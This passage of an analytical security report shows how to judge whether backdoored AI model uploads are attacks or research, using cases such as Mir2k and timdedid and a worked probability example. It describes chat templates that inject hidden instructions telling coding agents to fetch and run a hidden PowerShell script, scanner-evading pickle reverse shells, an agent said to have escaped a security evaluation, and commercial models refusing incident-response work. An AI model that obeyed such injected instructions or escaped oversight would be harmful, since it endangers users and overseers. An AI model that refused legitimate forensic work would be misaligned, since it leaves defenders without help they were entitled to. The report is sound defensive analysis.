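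ollie communicated with its command server through Tor, a network that hides where a server is. An analyst therefore has no hosting company or registered domain to compare with other attacks. The server's Tor address would still be an excellent link if another program used it, because each such address comes from a secret key that only its operator should have.

Mir2k fits the definition of a campaign, though a short and small one, with a stealer, two poisoned models, a series of changes and preparations for more. Giving its 12 empty repositories the same weight as 12 further attacks would be a mistake.

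### timdedid

The same scan found three models from an account called timdedid, which were also "uncensored" GGUF models with altered templates. Düzgün treats timdedid and Mir2k as separate actors, and the details support this. The timdedid files contained no hidden program, and their templates targeted coding agents, whereas Mir2k's were written to persuade people. Researchers had published the general method months earlier, so two strangers could easily have picked it up.

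When the user's message contained the words "What is", the timdedid template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a PowerShell script and run it in a hidden window. A developer who asked "What is wrong with this function?" would have triggered it, but a tester who typed "Hello" would have seen an ordinary reply. The instruction could do nothing by itself if the model had no permission to run commands.

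ThreatRoundup reports that the three models were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, though one repository was named as if it held Qwen3.8. Publishing the same file under three names is some evidence that the uploader wanted more people to find it, but it is weaker evidence of a campaign than three different attacks would be.

Another copy was still on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads on 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified it without downloading the model. The SHA-256 value in Ollama's manifest, a published list of a model's parts and their fingerprints, was identical to the one in Düzgün's report. This proves that the file was the same, and the matching account name makes a common uploader very likely.

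Nobody recovered the script that the agents were supposed to fetch. It could have been an infostealer, a miner or, conceivably, a harmless test. The missing script matters because anonymity alone doesn't show that an uploader was an attacker, since researchers had also uploaded poisoned templates anonymously to test Hugging Face's scanners.

The script was on a WordPress site that ThreatRoundup describes as compromised, which is evidence against a test. If the site was compromised, the attacker had broken into a stranger's website or used someone else's break-in, and an honest researcher would not have permission to do either. The hidden window is weaker evidence, since a researcher might imitate a real attack closely.

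The uploader was therefore probably malicious, but the payload remains unknown. Düzgün's word "campaign" is harder to justify here than for Mir2k, because the known activity is one file, published four times, with one instruction in its template. Anyone repeating the label should add that the script, which may be the only thing that could show what the attacker wanted, is missing.

### Naming a group or a country

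Linking uploads to one another is easier than linking them to a person. Reports on the fake Privacy Filter illustrate how quickly the evidence thins out. The Hacker News writes that security researchers attribute ValleyRAT exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. A reader could conclude that Silver Fox made the fake Privacy Filter. Neither that article nor HiddenLayer draws this conclusion, which would need at least four steps:

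1. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter controlled the domain when it distributed the other Windows program.
2. The people who ran that program also ran the npm attack.
3. The npm attack really delivered ValleyRAT.
4. Only Silver Fox uses ValleyRAT.

If an analyst is 80% sure of each step, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These percentages are invented, and the third step is probably safer than the others, but a chain of reasonable guesses can still lead to a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right. The fourth step is especially likely to become false over time, because malware leaks and changes hands, as VShell did.

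The malware itself doesn't strengthen the connection. The fake Privacy Filter installed an infostealer, not ValleyRAT. The data the infostealer sent to its server included a field named `build_token`, which a seller could use to tell customers' copies apart. HiddenLayer doesn't explain the field, which could just as well identify versions made by one group.

Language is even weaker evidence. The Mir2k template contained a system message in French, and a folder path in the evidence included the username "MoH". ThreatRoundup reports these traces but ties neither Mir2k nor timdedid to any known group. People in many countries speak French, an attacker can write in a foreign language to mislead investigators, and an AI model can write French for someone who doesn't speak it. A username can be a nickname or belong to a previous owner of the computer.

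Pluto Security's attribution of the Qwen2 mining campaign was similarly limited. According to Antipov, it attributed the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, but this does not identify a government or a particular group. Even the secrets that the ARTEX agent leaked did not reveal a name.

An uncertain connection can still be useful to defenders. A company that finds the fake Privacy Filter on one of its machines has reason to check its JavaScript projects for trevlo too. The check takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the chance that one operator is behind both is well below half. Publicly accusing a group or a country requires much stronger evidence, because a wrong accusation can harm people who had nothing to do with the attack.

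## Reaching a verdict and saying how sure it is

The payload, the lure, the traces of victims and the links to other uploads often support different conclusions. The nullifAI models, for instance, had a working reverse shell but nothing to attract users. An analyst still has to give the hub or an employer a judgement, which may turn out to be wrong.

Intelligence agencies routinely make judgements like this. The American ones follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Under ICD 203, analysts should compare rival explanations, say how likely their conclusion is and name the findings that would change it. The same steps work for a suspicious model.

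### Four explanations and the evidence that separates them

An upload with a working payload usually has one of four explanations:

- A researcher or bug hunter made it to show that an attack works.
- A tester made it to check a company's defences, with the company's permission.
- A criminal made it as a rehearsal, to see whether the file runs and whether scanners react.
- A criminal made it as part of an active campaign.

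Outsiders are likely to overlook the possibility that an attack is an authorized company test, because the permission is private and the tester has good reason to make the attack look real. An authorized test can also go beyond its agreed limits. Elastic connects the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with an agent that had escaped from an OpenAI security evaluation.

An attacker's rehearsal is the hardest case to recognise because it may look just like a researcher's test until weeks later, when the same code turns up under a convincing name.

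People tend to settle on the explanation that looks best and then collect evidence for it, without noticing that the evidence would fit the other explanations equally well. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however alarming it is. The analyst provisionally keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most in its favour.

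For a poisoned model, the table might look like this. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Finding | Researcher | Company tester | Rehearsal | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working reverse shell | Sometimes | Often | Often | Often |
| A password stealer | Hardly ever | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| A careful copy of a popular model's page | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
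| Other uploads that use the same private server | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| A bug report dated before anyone found the file | Often | Rarely | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| Commands sent to strangers' machines | Hardly ever | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| No victim has come forward | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always | Usually |

A reverse shell is poor evidence for telling a proof of concept from an active attack campaign, although it gets most of the attention in published reports. A dated bug report is much better evidence, and an analyst can sometimes get one by asking the hub or a bounty programme.

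Put together, the work goes like this:

1. Write down exactly what is under judgement: the repository, the commit hash and the date.
2. List the explanations before reading what anyone else concluded.
3. For each piece of evidence, estimate how often each explanation would produce it.
4. Set aside evidence that fits all of them about equally.
5. Group findings that have a common cause, and count each group once.
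6. Look for the finding that would best separate the leading explanations, and ask whoever holds it.
7. State the verdict, the confidence behind it and what would overturn it.

The sixth step often leads to a company, such as the hosting firm, which knows who rented a server, or the hub, which knows which IP addresses an account logged in from. Neither has to share this with an outsider, but if one refuses, the investigator at least knows what information is missing.

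### Words for likelihood and confidence

"Possibly malicious" can mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. ODNI avoids this ambiguity by giving each likelihood term a range of probabilities. It offers two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
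| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well founded that judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence and the analyst's grasp of the subject. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give an unfamiliar upload an even chance of being hostile, but with low confidence, because a single new fact could change the estimate a lot. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two.

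Unlike the likelihood terms, "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence have no agreed meaning. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version lists what confidence may be based on but doesn't define the levels. Readers therefore learn little from a confidence level without the reasons for it.

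Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* covers ARTEX, the penetration-testing tool behind one set of poisoned models. It reports that Amazon's decoy systems captured the working records of ARTEX agents that had been stealing keys since 3 October 2026. Amazon concluded "with moderate confidence" that the operators were various groups linked to China, citing prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time, targets that matched Chinese interests and tools that such groups favour. The language and the time setting would both follow from an operator living in China, so they are closer to one reason than two, and neither shows that a government was involved.

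The scale has critics among the analysts it was written for. One experienced analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that they used the ICD 203 framework in only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited. The analyst also objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour in steps of five percentage points. That is true, but only the two extreme terms have ranges that narrow, and "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points. The evidence about an uploader's motives often supports nothing more precise than those two terms or "roughly even chance".

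Security firms choose their words more loosely. HiddenLayer said the fake Privacy Filter's popularity was "almost certainly" inflated, which on ODNI's scale would mean a probability of at least 95%. The names of the accounts that liked the repository support that much confidence about the likes. HiddenLayer published no similar evidence about the downloads, though someone who buys hundreds of likes would probably inflate the downloads too. Its phrase "possibly linked" doesn't correspond to any probability on the scale, because it could describe almost any two attacks.

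### The main cases side by side

None of the finders gave a probability that the uploader meant harm. The last column below gives one in ODNI's probability terms, counting both rehearsals and campaigns as harmful intent.

| Case | What the finder concluded | Main evidence | What was missing | Did the uploader mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goober2 and the star23 models, 2024 | JFrog: dangerous, but perhaps a researcher's work | Reverse shells to real addresses, a warning on one page | Who ran the servers | Unlikely |
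| nullifAI, January 2025 | ReversingLabs: more like a proof of concept | A stock reverse shell, no lure | Whether the server answered | Roughly even chance |
| VShell files, mid-2025 | Rapid7: a malicious actor | A remote-control program and its command server | A lure, or any target | Likely |
| LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, March 2026 | halaali198: an attack in the wild | A reverse shell in a format that scanners miss | Whether the server answered, any other uploads | Unlikely |
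| test-lora-weights, May 2026 | Ali: consistent with malicious activity | Collection of private settings, contact with outside servers | Who ran the servers | Roughly even chance |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | HiddenLayer: malware, possibly part of a wider operation | An infostealer, a copied page, six linked repositories | The number of victims | Almost certain |
| Qwen2 miners, autumn 2026 | Pluto Security, as Antipov reports: a campaign for money | 31 linked repositories, about $5,000 in mining income | A victim's own account | Almost certain |
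| ARTEX models, November 2026 | JFrog, as ThreatRoundup reports: a campaign | A credential stealer, secrets leaked by the agent | A victim, and the person who set the task | Very likely |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Düzgün: a campaign | A hidden remote-access program and a template that starts it | The number of infections | Almost certain |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Düzgün: a campaign | Hidden instructions to coding agents | The script they were told to run | Likely |
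| Fake game cheats, November 2026 | JFrog, as TechRadar reports: a campaign | An infostealer, 3,501 linked pages, several waves | A known group, the number of victims | Almost certain |

The game cheats, though not poisoned models, show that evidence of a campaign can be strong even when nobody knows who is responsible. JFrog couldn't tie the malware to any known family or group, but the linked accounts and repeated waves are enough to show a sustained effort to reach strangers.

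In the four cases where harmful intent is almost certain, the finders had evidence of both a harmful payload and an effort to reach people. Three of the four also involved many linked uploads. The payloads in the doubtful cases could do just as much damage to a machine, but there is little to show whom the uploader hoped to reach.

No finder had a victim's account of the damage, so an analyst who required one before calling a case an attack would have to reject all eleven, including a miner that had earned thousands of dollars.

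### A worked example: LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model

On 27 March 2026 a user named NoSpaceAvailable uploaded a model to Hugging Face under the organisation name LQCTestingSpace. Three days later Hala Ali, who publishes as halaali198, found and reported it. Hugging Face removed it.

The settings file described a Qwen2 language model with 24 layers. Ali estimated that such a model would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. It held a pickle with a plain-text command that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server. The uploader had packed the pickle in an old archive format that PyTorch could still open. Ali wrote that the scanners expected PyTorch's newer format and either failed to read this one or skipped it.

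Ali classified the upload as malicious and called it the first confirmed use of this published scanner bypass against a real platform. The technical finding is sound, since the command is readable and does only one thing. The claim that scanners missed the upload is a little weaker than it looks, because some scanners still listed their scans as queued.

Calling the model an attack "in the wild" implies that it was aimed at real targets, and the evidence for that is thin. Ali treats the Qwen2 settings as a disguise, but also notes that the settings file let people load the model with the usual one-line command. A tester would have needed a settings file for the same reason. Neither the organisation's name nor the model's mentions Qwen, so someone looking for a Qwen2 model had little reason to choose this one. The name "TestingSpace" suggests an experiment, though only weakly.

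One author made all 12 commits to the repository, seven on 27 March between 09:50 and 11:24 and five the next day between 14:50 and 15:01. (Ali's text counts six in the first session, perhaps leaving out the commit that created the repository.) Ali thinks the attacker was refining the payload. The uploader was clearly refining something and, since the hub scans every new commit, may have been changing the file and watching the scan badge. A researcher, a company tester or a criminal rehearsing an attack could have done that. It fits less well with a finished campaign, in which the uploader would want the repository to look settled. The contents of the 12 versions would show what changed, but nobody has published them.

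We can infer little about victims from the 108 downloads, both for the usual reasons and because PyTorch's restricted loader should have blocked this file. That loader had been the default for over a year by then. The shell would have opened only on a machine with an older version of PyTorch or with the protection turned off. Ali doesn't report that anyone was infected or that the server responded.

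#### The calculation

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. A ratio of 4 means the evidence is four times as common when the first explanation is true as when the second is. For simplicity, the first explanation here is that the uploader meant harm (a rehearsal or a campaign), and the second is that they didn't (a researcher or a company tester). All three ratios are assumptions.

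| Evidence | Assumed ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A live reverse shell, aimed at a real address | 4 | Most demonstrations do something milder |
| A weak lure | 0.5 | People who want victims usually try harder to attract them |
| A format that scanners miss | 1.5 | Criminals need to avoid scanners, but researchers enjoy beating them |
| All three multiplied | 3 | |

The analyst also needs prior odds, which are the odds of harmful intent before considering this evidence. The rule is

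final odds = prior odds × 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = prior odds × 3.

If the evidence triples the odds, an analyst who starts at 1 to 9 ends at 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, while an analyst who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. On ODNI's scale, the first verdict is "unlikely" and the second is "likely", although the two analysts agree about every piece of evidence.

The disagreement is about how common attackers are among uploads of this kind. JFrog's 2024 estimate that ten of about 100 flagged models were "truly malicious" gives some support for odds of 1 to 9, though that estimate is old and wasn't about motives. The criminal campaigns of 2026 might lead someone to choose even odds, but most of them involved stealers and miners, not a bare reverse shell.

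The prior must also not include evidence that the analyst counts again later. If the even odds came from looking only at uploads with live reverse shells, the prior already accounts for the shell, and the analyst should leave out the ratio of 4. The remaining ratios multiply to 0.75, which gives 43% instead of 75%.

#### Evidence that isn't independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are unrelated, and here they probably aren't. Someone testing a scanner needs a payload that the scanner ought to catch, and a reverse shell is an obvious choice. The shell and the evasive format may therefore both come from one decision to test scanners.

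Treating related features as independent can substantially overstate the evidence for an attack. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 hostile uploads contain a live shell and 300 use an evasive format. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 100 contain a live shell and 200 use an evasive format, which gives the ratios of 4 and 1.5. If the two features were unrelated, 120 hostile uploads and 20 demonstrations would have both, a ratio of 6. But if scanner testers often combine them, 50 demonstrations might have both. The ratio for the pair would then fall from 6 to 2.4, and the total, including the weak lure, from 3 to 1.2.

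| Prior odds of harm | If the evidence is unrelated | If the shell and the format go together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 25% | 12% |
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 29% |
| Even | 75% | 55% |

The same mistake can also make an upload look too innocent. An analyst might count the test-like name, the tiny file and the missing mention of Qwen as three separate signs of a weak lure, each with a ratio of 0.5. The combined ratio for all the evidence would then be 0.75, and even prior odds would give a probability of 43%. But all three would be expected if the uploader wasn't trying to attract anyone, so they should count as one sign.

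Ali and Case's 2026 paper also lists this model as real-world malware, but it shares an author with the advisory, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

#### The verdict

Prior odds of 1 to 3 seem reasonable here, somewhat above JFrog's old estimate because criminals have since used the hub more. With the correction for related evidence, the result is 29%. An analyst could write:

> On 30 March 2026, the weight file in LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model contained a reverse shell to a rented server. Loading the file without PyTorch's restrictions would have run the shell. The uploader is unlikely to have meant to harm anyone. Confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody has published who rented the server, whether it answered or what else the uploader made. Another upload with the same server and a convincing lure, or commands sent to a stranger's machine, would reverse the judgement. A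 bug report dated before 30 March would strongly support the judgement.

A campaign is even less likely, because the 29% also covers rehearsals. Even if campaigns made up half of that, their probability would be below 15%, or "very unlikely". For now, the upload belongs with the live payloads of unclear purpose. Amazon could probably change that in an afternoon by checking who paid for the server and what connected to it.

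### Where verdicts go wrong

#### Firms that sell protection

Most published verdicts come from companies that sell scanners or advice, and reports of attacks sell more of both than reports of bug hunters' experiments. The ReversingLabs article on nullifAI credits the company's own product with flagging the models and invites readers to get in touch. A firm also risks little by calling a test an attack, because the anonymous uploader is unlikely to complain, but it could be embarrassed if it called an attack a test.

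This is a reason to check the verdict, but not to dismiss the findings. Outsiders can test the technical claims, as KIberblick did when it matched a file on Ollama to the fingerprint in Düzgün's report, but they can rarely test a claim about motive. ReversingLabs' remark that the models looked like a proof of concept therefore carries extra weight, because the more alarming reading would have suited the company better.

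Independent researchers have incentives too, because the first sighting of an attack in the wild earns more attention than another test file. In March 2026, Ali called lqc_model malicious without qualification. In May, Ali said only that the behaviour of test-lora-weights was "consistent with malicious activity", although that model read private settings and contacted several outside servers, which suggested theft more strongly than lqc_model's behaviour did. Ali also asked Hugging Face in May to check the account for related uploads. The same check could have settled a good deal about lqc_model.

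#### Labels that change in retelling

Each writer who summarises a finding has less room than the last and usually cuts the doubt. Coverage of nullifAI lost its doubt over 15 months. Help Net Security quoted ReversingLabs' view that the models looked more like a proof of concept. SC Media's *Hugging Face compromised with malicious AI models* kept the phrase in the text, but its headline suggests a break-in at the hub. By May 2026, The Next Web was writing about "the attackers who designed nullifAI" without mentioning a proof of concept.

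The Next Web also described the nullifAI technique directly after JFrog's count of more than 100 dangerous models, so a reader could conclude that all of them used it, when ReversingLabs had found it in two. The name adds to the confusion because it sounds like one a criminal group would give its own tool, but ReversingLabs coined it.

A firm can also drop a caveat from the summary when it updates its own report. In the first version of HiddenLayer's report on the fake Privacy Filter, the summary described the download count as "likely artificially inflated". The updated summary gives the count without that warning, which now appears only further down. Anyone who read only the new summary could easily have taken the figure at face value, as Fadilpašić did when he wrote "240,000 computers".

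Retelling can also make a case look more innocent. goober2's reverse shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* called that network the "apparent origin" of goober2 and many other flagged models, and took it as a sign that researchers had made them. But the address is where the victim's machine would have connected, and the uploader may have been somewhere else.

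A reliable way to check a later label is to go back to the first report and see whether the finder discusses intent. If not, the label came from somebody else.

#### Missing victims

Sceptics make the opposite error when they treat an absence of victims as proof that an upload was harmless. Suppose one hostile upload in 20 leads to a victim's public report, and harmless uploads never do. The absence of a report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so an analyst who thought an upload had a 50% chance of being hostile should lower that to about 49%.

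The ratio would be much lower if someone with good records had looked and found nothing. A hosting company that saw no connections to a command server could say with some authority that the payload had reached nobody. But that would still not show what the uploader wanted.

Aikido handled this well when it found the 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face. The fake login forms made the intent obvious, but the harm was unknown. Aikido had no data on visitors, so it didn't estimate how many people had typed in a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 23 of the pages had been online for more than a year, but Aikido warned that the pages' age didn't show how long they had been catching victims.

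### One upload, one date

A verdict describes particular files at a particular time. Mir2k's chat templates were ordinary until 26 November 2026, so an analyst could correctly have called them harmless on the 25th and hostile on the 27th. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found, but KIberblick notes that this doesn't remove the files from anyone's computer. A verdict without a commit hash and a date could therefore mislead someone who has a different copy.

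Judgements about a technique also go out of date, and those about poisoned chat templates did so in 16 months. Fogel (2025) described the first demonstration on 9 July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Pillar Security had altered the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model inserted a hostile script when a user asked for a web page but behaved normally when asked for a joke or a recipe.

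Pillar had told Hugging Face in June. The company replied that this was a website display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider it in future designs. The site showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so the other files could contain different templates that visitors didn't see there. LM Studio, whose program runs models on home computers, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Fogel objected that this was hard for users to do because LM Studio loaded templates automatically and didn't show them while users were choosing a model.

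At the time, an analyst who found a poisoned template would have had good reason to suspect a researcher. Splunk later said that Pillar's post hadn't demonstrated a widespread exploit, and it found no malicious templates in its own survey in January 2026. The anonymous uploads described in February came from Fogel and a larger team. On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported the Mir2k and timdedid models and said they showed the method in use in real attacks.

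The attacks may have started before that report, because the *Canary* audit is probably older and some of its 24 templates could have belonged to real attackers.

The prior odds that a poisoned template is an attack should therefore be higher in December 2026 than in July 2025, even if the two files are identical. How much higher is a guess, because there are only two known attackers and an unknown number of researchers have copied the published method. ODNI tells analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the previous one and what changed their minds. An analyst who set aside an odd template as probable research in early 2026 has good reason to check that account again.

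## What to do once a verdict is reached

The owner of a computer that may have run a live payload should disconnect it from the network without waiting for a verdict. Most other steps depend on the verdict.

### A demonstration

The analyst should save the files and the commit hash, then write to ask the uploader to put a warning at the top of the description page, let only named reviewers download the file, and replace any live reverse shell with code that writes a marker file. The uploader's reply is also a check on the verdict, because a researcher can often point to a dated bug report.

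GitHub similarly recommends trying to settle a complaint with the researcher before reporting abuse. If criminals start using a researcher's exploit in a widespread attack, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by putting it behind a login. It removes the content only as a last resort, and it tries to notify the owner and accepts appeals.

Hugging Face has also sometimes let owners fix flagged content. In one case, staff flagged a Space because its gallery broke the content rules, but the owner could still edit it, and staff offered to restore it after a fix. The complaint wasn't about malware, but the same arrangement would suit a researcher who only needs to add a warning.

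An analyst who decides that a model is a harmless demonstration should also check that the maker of the affected scanner or library knows about the flaw and can fix it. Picklescan kept mishandling broken files, as the nullifAI models showed, until ReversingLabs reported the problem.

### A payload of unclear purpose

An unclear case should go to the hub, preferably in private. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users can report a repository from its menu as an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other". There is no category for malware, and the report opens a public discussion. This warns visitors, but the uploader can also read it and may shut down the payload's server before anyone has examined it. For a live payload, a better route is the private e-mail address for security concerns given in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's account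 of its July break-in.

A useful report to the hub includes the commit hash, the file's fingerprint, the server address and a short account of what the code does. It should also include how sure the analyst is about intent.

The owner of a machine that may have loaded the file should treat it as compromised until the evidence shows otherwise:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, because some malware exists only in memory.
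2. Find out whether anyone loaded the model or only downloaded it. Because of the flaw that CERT/CC described, a hostile Python file in the Transformers cache doesn't prove that its code ran.
3. Check whether the payload could have run, given the operating system, the version of PyTorch and the remote-code setting.
4. Search the network logs for the payload's server address.
5. If the answers don't rule out an infection, rebuild the machine and replace every password and key that was on it.

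A company whose machines all used PyTorch's restricted loader could probably have stopped at the third step for lqc_model, the reverse shell in an old PyTorch format.

### A campaign

Victims of a campaign need instructions they can follow the same day. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter and told anyone who had run its files on Windows to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it. The malware had hidden some traces of its activity, so a machine that looked clean could still have been infected.

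An attacker may also steal any new password set on the infected computer, so HiddenLayer advised against logging in to anything from it before wiping it. Victims should then replace their credentials from another device. They should also end their open browser sessions, because an attacker with a stolen session cookie can get into an account without the password or the second login step. HiddenLayer told owners of cryptocurrency to move it to a new wallet created on a clean device.

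Hugging Face did much the same after its own break-in. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials the attacker had reached and began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to the police.

Hugging Face reports that commercial models refused to help with its investigation, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. With that model, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

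#### Cutting off the rest of the attack

Reporting one repository rarely stops a campaign. The analyst should search for the same code, fingerprints and server addresses elsewhere on the hub, then on other hubs such as ModelScope and Ollama, where copies of poisoned models have turned up.

Other companies may control a more important part of the attack than the hub does. The scripts in all seven repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter fetched their instructions from one page on a text-sharing site. If the site had deleted that page, copies already on people's computers would also have stopped working. Hosting companies and domain registrars can shut down other parts of the attack, and hosting companies may have records of who connected.

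An analyst also has to decide whether to publish before the hub acts. HiddenLayer published the first version of its warning while the fake Privacy Filter was still among the top trending repositories, and Düzgün published while all five GGUF models were online. Early publication warns the attacker and attracts curious downloaders, but it is usually right when a working infostealer is reaching the public, because every hour can bring new victims. A short wait does less harm when there is a single upload with no known victims.

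The published indicators should be narrow enough that other companies can act on them safely. Blocking the whole text-sharing site rather than the one page would have inconvenienced many innocent users. Because attackers can easily change a file's fingerprint, some firms also publish YARA rules, which describe patterns that a family of files has in common. JFrog published two for the ARTEX models, and ThreatRoundup advises running them over a company's saved models. A list of indicators should also give the account's permanent ID where there is one. The ARTEX account kept the same ID when it changed its name, so a list with only the first name would have missed its later uploads.

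After the hub disables the repositories, an analyst should keep searching for the code and the server addresses for at least several weeks, because the Qwen2 miners were back within days and the ARTEX account within five hours.

### The costs of the two errors

If an analyst mistakes a campaign for a proof of concept, people whose passwords are already on a criminal's server don't learn that they need to change them, and other companies don't learn which addresses to block.

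The opposite error is cheaper, at least for the owner of a machine. Suppose that rebuilding a server and replacing its keys takes 20 hours of work, and that leaving an attacker on it would eventually cost 400 hours. Rebuilding is worthwhile if

probability that an attacker has access × 400 > 20,

that is, if the probability is above 5%. The hours are invented, but the loss is usually much larger than the cost of rebuilding. An owner can therefore reasonably rebuild a server even when the uploader was probably a researcher.

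Publicly calling an upload part of a campaign requires stronger evidence than warning users about it, because a warning can protect them without that label. If the label is wrong, staff at other companies will look for an operation that doesn't exist, and a researcher's reputation can suffer. An uploader who thinks Hugging Face wrongly removed a file can, according to ConductAtlas, complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, but there is no such procedure for correcting a label that has spread through security blogs.

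Wrong labels also distort later verdicts, because analysts base their prior odds on published cases. If an analyst knows of 20 similar uploads, two of them hostile, the prior odds of harmful intent are 1 to 9, and evidence that triples those odds gives a probability of 25%. If earlier reports had mislabelled three of the 18 demonstrations as attacks, the prior odds would appear to be 1 to 3, and the same evidence would give 50%. The analyst would then be more likely to mislabel the next demonstration too.

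### What hubs do, and where removal falls short

Hugging Face shows the results of its own scans beside those of Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal. A VirusTotal warning links to the full public report, so users can see the reasons for it. According to SecurityBrief, JFrog's method found 25 malicious models that the other scanners had missed.

A scan label helps people who have yet to download a file, but it doesn't reach those who already have a copy. Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. That is fair to someone who uploaded the file by mistake, but later visitors may not realise that the repository once held malware.

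Disabling a repository stops further downloads from it, and Hugging Face has usually done this quickly after a report. It removed the nullifAI models within a day and the ARTEX models on the day they appeared. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter on 7 May and reported early the next morning that it was gone. Hugging Face blocked the five GGUF models within two days of Düzgün's post, as Dobler reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

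The nullifAI models apparently went undetected for months, so for uploads like these the hub would gain more from earlier detection than from faster removal. Faster removal matters more for the fake Privacy Filter, because a repository at the top of the trending list can reach many people within hours.

Removing a model from a hub doesn't remove copies elsewhere, so Dobler told readers to check which models were on their own computers. Users also sometimes preserve removed models deliberately. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of Civitai, another model-sharing site, saved models that the site was banning and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Those models were not malware, and few people would knowingly archive an infostealer, but someone might well copy an "uncensored" model without knowing what was in its template.

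#### Changes in 2026

Hugging Face's content policy did not change, at least up to October. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it forbids malicious code, cryptocurrency mining and offering rewards for likes, and violations are "subject to immediate action". Bought likes could therefore justify action against a repository before anyone has analysed its payload.

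In June 2026 Hugging Face changed how publishers log in. Many companies upload models from a build system, which until then needed a stored Hugging Face token that could leak. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, since 8 June the build system has been able to prove its identity to the hub directly, without that token. On 12 June the company added service accounts for large organisations, whose tokens can be limited to the permissions that one task needs.

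Both changes make it harder to take over a trusted publisher with a leaked token. They don't help if an attacker can alter the build system, which would then upload the poisoned model with a valid identity. They also don't stop criminals who publish from their own accounts.

### What users can do whatever the verdict

Most users will never read a payload, but they can block many attacks without knowing who made them.

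| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing safetensors files | Code hidden in a pickle | Hostile Python files, scripts and chat templates |
| PyTorch 2.6 or later, with `weights_only` left on | Ordinary hostile pickles | Pickles that other software opens; custom code |
| Transformers newer than 5.8.1 and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later | Known flaws that got round the permission check | New flaws; code that the user allows |
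| Leaving the remote-code option off | Python files that run during loading | Scripts that the user starts by hand |
| Requesting a fixed commit | Later changes, including those by a new owner of an old name | A file that was hostile from the start |
| Comparing the file's size with the claimed model | Fakes without real weights | Working models with something added |
| Reviewing the chat template | Hidden instructions in the template | Backdoors in the weights |
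| Loading in isolation, without credentials | Theft of passwords and keys | Misleading answers; malware that escapes its container |
| Checking the publisher's signature | Changes made after signing; impostors | A malicious or compromised publisher |

In the real campaigns, the remote-code option mattered most. Leaving it off would have protected users from the Qwen2 miners. It would also have protected them from the ARTEX models if they had a current version of PyTorch and ran templates in a sandbox. No setting in a model library would have helped people who ran the fake Privacy Filter's scripts by hand.

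A fixed commit keeps any malicious code already in that version and misses the publisher's later repairs. A user who requested Mir2k's first version would have escaped the altered template but kept the hidden program. If the model's code comes from a second repository, that repository needs a fixed commit too.

The size check needs only a multiplication:

expected size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

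A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each should take about 14 gigabytes, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 10-kilobyte file labeled as a language model fails this size check, but the check is too rough to detect a small program at the end of a file of several gigabytes.

Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can find such a program and rebuild a clean file without it, though a backdoor in the weights would survive.

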